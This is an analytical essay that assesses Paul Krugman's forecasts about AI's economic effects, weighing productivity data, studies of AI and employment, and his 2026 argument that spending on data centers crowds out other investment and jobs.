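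Krugman told Brynjolfsson that the J-curve explanation made a lot of sense, and it is close to the electrification story in Krugman's 2023 column. But a J-curve can fit almost any record, because weak productivity can be explained by firms still investing and strong productivity by that investment paying off. The explanation is testable only if someone specifies when productivity should rise.

According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins his bet with Gordon if productivity outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029. It grew by 2.2 percent a year through 2025, so he needs only about 1.2 percent a year from then on. But much of his lead dates from before firms were using generative AI, so he could win even if AI contributes little to productivity growth.

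In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the payoff had started and that the economy was moving into the J-curve's "harvest phase" (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He reasoned that new figures had cut reported payroll growth for 2025 by about 403,000 jobs while output had held up, so each worker must have produced more. He estimated that productivity grew 2.7 percent that year, against an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted this in Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics*. He thought caution was reasonable but that the numbers "hardly push the other way".

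The gap between 2.7 and 1.4 percent annual productivity growth matters a lot if it lasts. Over ten years, output per hour would rise 30.5 percent at the faster rate and 14.9 percent at the slower one, leaving the faster economy about 14 percent ahead. After one year it would be only 1.3 percent ahead, which is within the range of normal fluctuations.

The official figures for 2025 were lower than Brynjolfsson's estimate. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth at 2.2 percent on an annual-average basis, and revised figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* put it at 2.1 percent. His estimate is closer to growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, which was first reported as 2.8 percent and later revised to 2.5 percent. By either measure, "liftoff" does not describe 2025 well, because productivity had already grown by 3.0 percent in 2024. The years before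 that are little help in dating any upturn. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, thinks the rise and fall during the pandemic was mostly spurious, caused by changes in who was working and how fully firms used their capacity.

Noah Smith accepts that productivity is booming but doubts that people using AI at work are the reason. His *Something feels weird about this economy* (2026), which does not discuss Krugman's forecast, relies partly on the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who found that the biggest swing was in manufacturing. Tedeschi thinks AI is probably behind it, but through demand for data centers and the valuable equipment inside them. Smith also notes that firms have been running their machines and buildings for more hours. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's estimates of total factor productivity, which remove that effect, show a moderate burst in 2023 and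 2024 that faded in 2025, with little left by early 2026. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts growth in the adjusted measure at 0.07 percent over four quarters, against about 2.5 percent for labor productivity.

These figures are evidence against the view that productivity gains from AI have already begun, but they are weaker evidence about whether gains will come. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, describes a San Francisco Fed brief which found that labor productivity also sped up before total factor productivity in the mid-1990s. The researchers wrote that the economy may be in the early stages of an AI boom that will be clear only in retrospect. AI use also has plenty of room to grow. In June 2026, about 38 percent of firms with 250 or more employees and about 20 percent of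 the smallest firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy*.

### Whether AI will follow the internet's path

Past delays between the arrival of a new technology and its productivity gains may be a poor guide to AI if AI can do a growing share of intellectual work, including improving AI. Neither the electric motor nor the internet could do research by itself. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve say that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development.

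Recent forecasting results encourage this view. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone's were too low. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard math benchmark, by the end of the year, and by September the best score was 94 percent.

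People who bet on slow progress in AI have therefore done badly, but faster progress alone does not refute a forecast about GDP. Even $100 billion is only about 0.3 percent of American GDP.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas had argued for separating capabilities from growth a month before Todd's post. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they say an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, though they stop short of a forecast. They direct their argument at people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15 percent, rather than at Krugman.

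They grant that a standard growth model can produce explosive growth. Normally each extra machine adds less than the last, because there are only so many people to work with the machines. If machines can replace those people, that limit weakens or disappears. But for growth to explode, automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, people must keep spending heavily on what it produces, firms must find buyers and invest, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value, and automated research must make technology improve explosively, all at the same time.

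Partial automation alone would not sustain faster productivity growth. If AI took over a fifth of all the hours people work, at no cost, and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 25 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 2.3 percent a year. The gains would then stop unless AI took over more work or found better ways to do the rest. Automated research could keep the gains coming, which is why so much of the disagreement is about it, but people would still have to build the new factories and test the new drugs.

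Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. Doubling an economy in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and making it ten times as large requires 16.6 percent. They have bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent or more in any year through 2033.

More debate may not settle how much AI will speed up growth. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent. Growth models haven't closed the gap either, because they produce explosive or ordinary growth depending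 on their assumptions.

When Krugman's column came out in 2023, Cowen noted in a short comment on Marginal Revolution that Krugman had written nothing about the people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. He guessed, with some sympathy, that Krugman, like most economists, had spent a lifetime studying how decentralized systems adjust. Krugman also likes to test ideas with small "toy models", so Cowen told the pessimists to bring him one. Economists now have such models for growth, at least, and can use them to work out which assumptions matter, but not which are true.

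Moll and Imas support Krugman less than they first appear to. Growth of 4 to 5 percent would be more than double the current rate of about 2 percent. If growth reached that rate within ten years of his column, forecasters who had followed his advice not to change their projections would have been badly wrong.

### Scoring the 2023 forecast

Krugman's forecast for the following year has held up. Productivity grew quickly in 2024, but Carollo and colleagues judge that the pickup mostly predates the current AI technology. Figures by industry are another reason for caution about crediting AI. In early 2026, productivity was growing faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as information and finance, than in the least exposed ones, by 1.3 percentage points on the Federal Reserve's measure. But the gap was larger in early 2019, at 1.8 points, nearly four years before ChatGPT was released.

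Krugman's forecast for the next decade runs to 2033, but even then nobody will be able to tell whether it was right, because he limited it to models "in their current form". If growth takes off, he can fairly credit later models. If it doesn't, that will be weak evidence about what the 2023 models could have done, because firms stopped using them. His looser guess, that ChatGPT and its successors would be an economic story for the 2030s, is easier to test, because a large and clear effect on productivity before 2030 would count against it.

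The latest data do not show a surge in productivity growth. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures are volatile. Growth over the full year was 2.1 percent, slightly below the average since 1947.

Jason Furman's estimates support this. In July he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour rose by about 14 percent between late 2019 and late 2025. He was still optimistic because he thought only about a tenth of firms had worked out how to use AI well. His preferred forecast was productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more pessimistic in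 the same article, calculating that total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

In November Furman still described the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". His estimate that the AI boom has raised GDP by 0.6 percent excludes productivity gains and counts only the demand that comes from building data centers and from higher share prices. Krugman did not anticipate that demand in his 2023 column. A strict scorer could hold this against him, since spending on data centers and their equipment is now about 2.5 percent of GDP. But Furman's model suggests that even if the buildout continued at the pace expected for the end of 2026, it would leave GDP only about 0.45 percent higher by the end of 2028.

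## His forecasts about automation, jobs and wages

In September 1996, Krugman's anniversary essay for The New York Times Magazine, *White Collars Turn Blue*, described a future in which computers had wiped out most office work. It appeared almost two years before he compared the internet to the fax machine, and he later confused it with his Red Herring article. The essay was a thought experiment, as the editors had asked contributors to write as if from 2096. In a column that Truthout later published, Krugman recalled that only he had followed the instructions, and he called the essay's premise a "conceit".

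### Educated workers and the value of a degree

The essay's reasoning was ordinary economics. When an economy becomes very good at producing something, the product gets cheap and takes fewer people to make, which is why America has so few farmers. Krugman expected the same to happen to routine information processing, with some office jobs lost to computers and others to cheaper workers abroad. He expected work that depends on common sense about the physical world to last, and his narrator reports that there are still no robot plumbers. By the narrator's time, six or twelve months of training in carpentry pays nearly as much as a master's degree, and college enrollment has fallen by almost two-thirds. Most of the displaced office workers find other jobs, so even this essay forecasts a change in what work pays rather than mass unemployment.

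Most of these predictions have until 2096 to come true, but one was about Krugman's own time. The narrator says people in 1996 should have seen that the graduate wage premium, the extra pay college graduates earn over people with only a high school education, would stop rising.

Krugman (2011) made a similar argument without the fiction in his column "Degrees and Dollars". He began with software that could search millions of legal documents, work that had once required many lawyers. He relied on the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had argued that computers replace tasks that follow explicit rules, whether people do them at a desk or on an assembly line. Few assembly-line jobs were left to lose, so he expected much of the next damage to fall on well-paid office workers. He added that it was no longer true that a degree guaranteed a good job, and that it was "becoming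 less true with each passing decade".

Gary Becker, a Nobel laureate in economics, and the judge Richard Posner answered Krugman by name a week later on their joint blog. In *Are Too Many Young People Going to College?*, Becker (2011) reported that college graduates earned about 35 percent more than people with only a high school diploma in 1980, and about 55 percent more in 2009. The share of workers with degrees also grew in that period, so demand for graduates must have grown even faster than supply. Posner pointed to rising college enrollment, which is weak evidence, as he half admitted, because students mostly assume that the future will resemble the recent past.

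Whether Krugman was right in 1996 depends on when the premium rose, which Becker's two figures do not show. Becker thought it was still rising in the 2000s, which would make Krugman's claim at least thirteen years early. Krugman wrote in 2012 that the premium had hardly changed since the early 1990s, so his 1996 claim would be correct. But Krugman (2026) says in *The New Inequality* that the returns to education mainly explain the rise in inequality between about 1980 and 2000, which would make the claim roughly four years early.

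The rule Krugman borrowed in 2011 is also out of date. Language models write code and summarize contracts without anyone first spelling out how, so they can do far more graduate work than his column suggested. This supports his forecast that office workers were more exposed than janitors but undermines his reason for it.

### Robots, monopoly and bargaining power

By the end of 2012 Krugman was more concerned with the gap between workers and owners than with the gap between graduates and other workers. In *Robots and robber barons*, Krugman (2012) noted that profits were at a record high in a depressed economy while wages had fallen as a share of national income. He offered two explanations, labor-saving technology and growing monopoly power, and said he didn't know how much each contributed.

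The Canadian economist Nick Rowe objected to the technological explanation, according to Bruegel's *Blogs review* (2012). If machines had become much more valuable relative to workers, firms should have been eager to borrow and buy more of them, and interest rates should have been high. But rates had been falling since before the recession. Krugman replied that monopoly could explain both high profits and low interest rates. A firm with little competition earns large profits on its existing capital, but it has a reason not to expand, because selling more would force it to cut its prices. This is a good answer, but it gives automation a smaller role in the explanation.

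Krugman (2013) gave technology a larger role in *Sympathy for the Luddites*. He wrote that labor's share of income had fallen sharply since about 2000, and that the International Labor Organization had found the same in many other countries, as one would expect if technology were hurting workers everywhere. He argued that retraining would not help people whose new skills might also lose their value. If this was right, he thought, a middle-class society would need a guaranteed minimum income, funded largely by taxes on profits and investment income.

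Six years later he was telling people to stop talking about robots. His March column, reprinted by Arkansas Online (2019), argued that automation was not a big part of what had happened to American workers over 40 years. He pointed out that coal output almost doubled between 1950 and 2000 while the number of miners fell from 470,000 to under 80,000, yet for much of that time most American workers' wages rose with productivity. He blamed the later stagnation on politics, especially a lower minimum wage after inflation and weaker unions, whose coverage of the private-sector workforce fell from about 25 percent in 1973 to 6 percent by 2019. In *Democrats, Avoid the Robot Rabbit Hole*, published that October, Krugman (2019) called automation a "pseudo-issue" and mocked the presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who wanted to give everyone a stipend because he believed machines were taking their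 jobs.

This is awkward for Krugman, who had proposed a minimum income in 2013 for much the same reason. But his proposal was conditional, and slow productivity growth gave him some reason to change his mind. He argued that if machines were replacing workers en masse, output per worker would be soaring. Even Woods (2019), in *Ep. 181 Don’t Blame Robots for Low Wages*, from a podcast devoted to rebutting Krugman, thought he was more or less right about robots, though badly wrong about unions.

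But slow productivity growth is better evidence against mass replacement of workers than against lower wages. Suppose a machine does for $19 what a worker did for $20. The firm will buy the machine, and the worker will have to look for another job, perhaps a worse one. The economy gains only a dollar. A lot of automation of this kind could hurt workers without raising national productivity much.

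Labor's share of income has continued to drift down, so Krugman's worry in 2012 and 2013 has held up better than his dismissal of the subject in 2019, although the decline doesn't show whether technology caused it. In *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, Tabarrok (2026) accepts the decline for the sake of argument but warns that some of it may come from how the statistics classify business owners' income. He also questions the assumption that income has moved from workers to owners. If labor's share falls from 65 to 60 percent while the economy grows by a fifth, for example, workers' total income still rises by about 11 percent.

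### Employment in jobs exposed to AI

Krugman has consistently doubted predictions of mass unemployment. He told Martin Wolf in June 2025 that he had lived through two waves of them, in the 1990s and the early 2010s, and that technological unemployment "never really seems to happen" except locally. He thinks people underrate the simpler explanation that unemployment is high when spending is too low. In *Technology and Jobs*, Krugman (2025) allowed that AI might be the exception, "although I'm skeptical".

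He was more worried about recent graduates. He told Wolf that their job opportunities had fallen dramatically, but so suddenly that he couldn't tell whether AI or something else, such as tariffs, had caused it.

Studies from 2025 differ on how much AI has affected employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, after they allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. They found no such fall among older workers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average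 effects larger than 1 percent on either pay or hours.

Both results could be right, because if firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the average worker's pay and hours will barely change. The American study is better evidence about young people, but AI's effect is hard to separate from that of the end of the pandemic hiring boom, which hit young programmers at about the same time. Carollo and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve in mid-2026, judged the effects on the labor market "small and somewhat mixed". They saw some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and thought most of the transition was still to come. Krugman's doubts about mass unemployment and his concern about graduates have therefore both held up so far.

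### The October 2026 reversal

Krugman changed his mind about AI and wages twice in 2026. *Technology, Capital and Skills* (Krugman, 2026), published in June, begins with the economist David Ricardo, who told Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers and took it back in 1821. Ricardo had come to believe in what economists now call capital-biased technological change, which is technical progress that raises the share of income going to owners of capital rather than workers. Krugman said he had moved the other way and was "somewhat less pessimistic" about capital and labor than a few months earlier. He was more worried that AI would make many traditional skills less valuable.

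By October 11 Krugman was "much more pessimistic". In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) attributed the change to the scale of spending on AI, the very small number of jobs it would create, and a new way of reading the data. He took the spending estimate from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). In March Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, had put the total at $8.2 trillion. By September he expected $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year.

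In 2012 Krugman worried that machines would replace workers. He now worries that data centers will absorb money that would otherwise have bought equipment for workers in other industries, which could happen even if AI turned out to be useless.

Krugman starts his calculation with a single data center. A typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The US has about $700,000 of fixed assets per worker, so the same money invested elsewhere would support about 11,700 jobs ($8.2 billion ÷ $700,000). The data center provides about 1 percent as many.

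The same division gives about 14 million jobs for $10 trillion. Krugman's figure is "roughly ten million", and he shows the derivation only to paying subscribers. Data center jobs cannot explain the difference, because $10 trillion would buy about 1,200 such campuses, which would employ fewer than 200,000 people in total. He may have assumed that capital per worker would be higher by 2032, or that some of the spending displaces nothing.

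| Share of the $10 trillion that displaces other investment | Capital per worker elsewhere | Jobs that capital would have supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $700,000 | 14.3 million |
| 100% | $1 million | 10 million |
| 70% | $700,000 | 10 million |
| 54% | $700,000 | 7.7 million |

The last row uses figures from Furman. By the third quarter of 2026, data-center spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Other private investment had fallen by 0.7 percent of GDP since 2023–24, which equals 54 percent of the extra data-center spending. Even 54 percent may be too high, because AI is not the only reason other investment fell. Factory construction, for instance, was unusually high in 2023 and 2024, when federal subsidies were paying for chip and battery plants.

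Krugman expects weaker demand for labor to hold down wages and give employers more power, not to put ten million people out of work. A rough calculation suggests how much lower wages might be. The United States has about 160 million workers, so losing the capital that equips 10 to 14 million of them would leave 6 to 9 percent less capital per worker. If capital's share of income is a third, output per hour would be 2 to 3 percent lower than otherwise, and in a standard model so would wages. That loss is serious, but much smaller than "ten million fewer workers" suggests. The calculation also leaves out anything AI produces. If AI made workers elsewhere 3 percent more productive by 2032, it could cancel the loss.

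### Whether data centers crowd out jobs

Few, if any, economists have responded to Krugman's October argument by name. The idea that AI crowds out other investment was already familiar. The economist Neil Dutta told Fortune (2025) that August that he found "a bit of crowding out" the most compelling explanation of AI's effect on the economy. Myers West, in *AI and the American Dream*, made a similar case to a Senate committee in June 2026, warning that manufacturers would be affected most. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, responded that month to Jennifer Harris's version of the argument. Krugman adds an estimate of jobs, which is the weaker part of his argument.

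The $700,000 average is a poor guide to the investment that AI displaces, because total fixed assets in American statistics include houses and roads as well as business equipment. A new house employs builders during construction but almost nobody afterward, so if data centers mainly displace houses, the permanent loss of jobs will be much smaller than the average implies. The loss could be larger if they displace offices and warehouses. Furman reports that over the past year, construction spending adjusted for costs fell by 13 percent for offices, 13 percent for warehouses and 22 percent for factories, so the displaced investment is not all housing.

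Because Krugman thinks AI crowds out other investment mainly by raising interest rates, housing is likely to suffer. Dallas Fed economists De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) give some support to the link between AI and interest rates. In *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, they argue that borrowing for data centers adds to the supply of long-term debt, and they see signs of this in the long-term bond market. But in *Warning*, a post about whether the Fed could rescue AI stocks, Krugman said that researchers have struggled to show that interest rates affect business investment at all. Rates matter most for things that last for decades, such as houses, and least for equipment that wears out quickly. Krugman also says AI could hurt businesses through scarce electricity and expensive memory chips, which don't depend on interest rates.

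Imports seem at first to weaken his argument further. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra data-center investment goes to imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) similarly reports that Fed economists calculated that imports offset 0.61 points of a 0.75-point contribution to GDP. A server built in Taiwan uses no American labor or concrete, so it takes few physical resources away from other American projects.

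Somebody still has to pay for imported servers, however. A country can invest more in one thing without investing less in others only if it saves more or borrows more from abroad. Furman finds that the overall trade balance has hardly changed, because the rest of the trade deficit shrank as imports for AI surged. This fits Krugman's claim that foreign money is not financing the boom as it did in the 1990s. Imports therefore reduce the competition for workers and materials much more than the competition for funds.

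The third condition is that the economy must be near full employment, since otherwise extra spending puts idle people to work. This holds for now, with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target. Yet when Furman estimated the boom's effects using the Fed's model, which allows for higher interest rates, he found that data centers had lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point. Including the rise in share prices brought the reduction to about 0.3 points. So far the boom has probably raised the demand for labor slightly, although a model of short-run spending is little help in predicting how well equipped workers will be in 2032.

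Krugman's figure of ten million also depends on the boom lasting until then. If the bubble bursts and brings the recession he warned of in November, companies will not spend the full $10 trillion, and what they do spend will crowd out much less.

His prediction about capital's share does not depend on the job count, but it faces a separate objection. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, which addresses the general argument and not Krugman, Albrecht points out that rapid progress makes last year's chips obsolete and that investors need compensation for the lost value. Much of a data center's income may therefore go to replacing its equipment. Labor's share of total income could then fall a good deal without making data center owners much richer.
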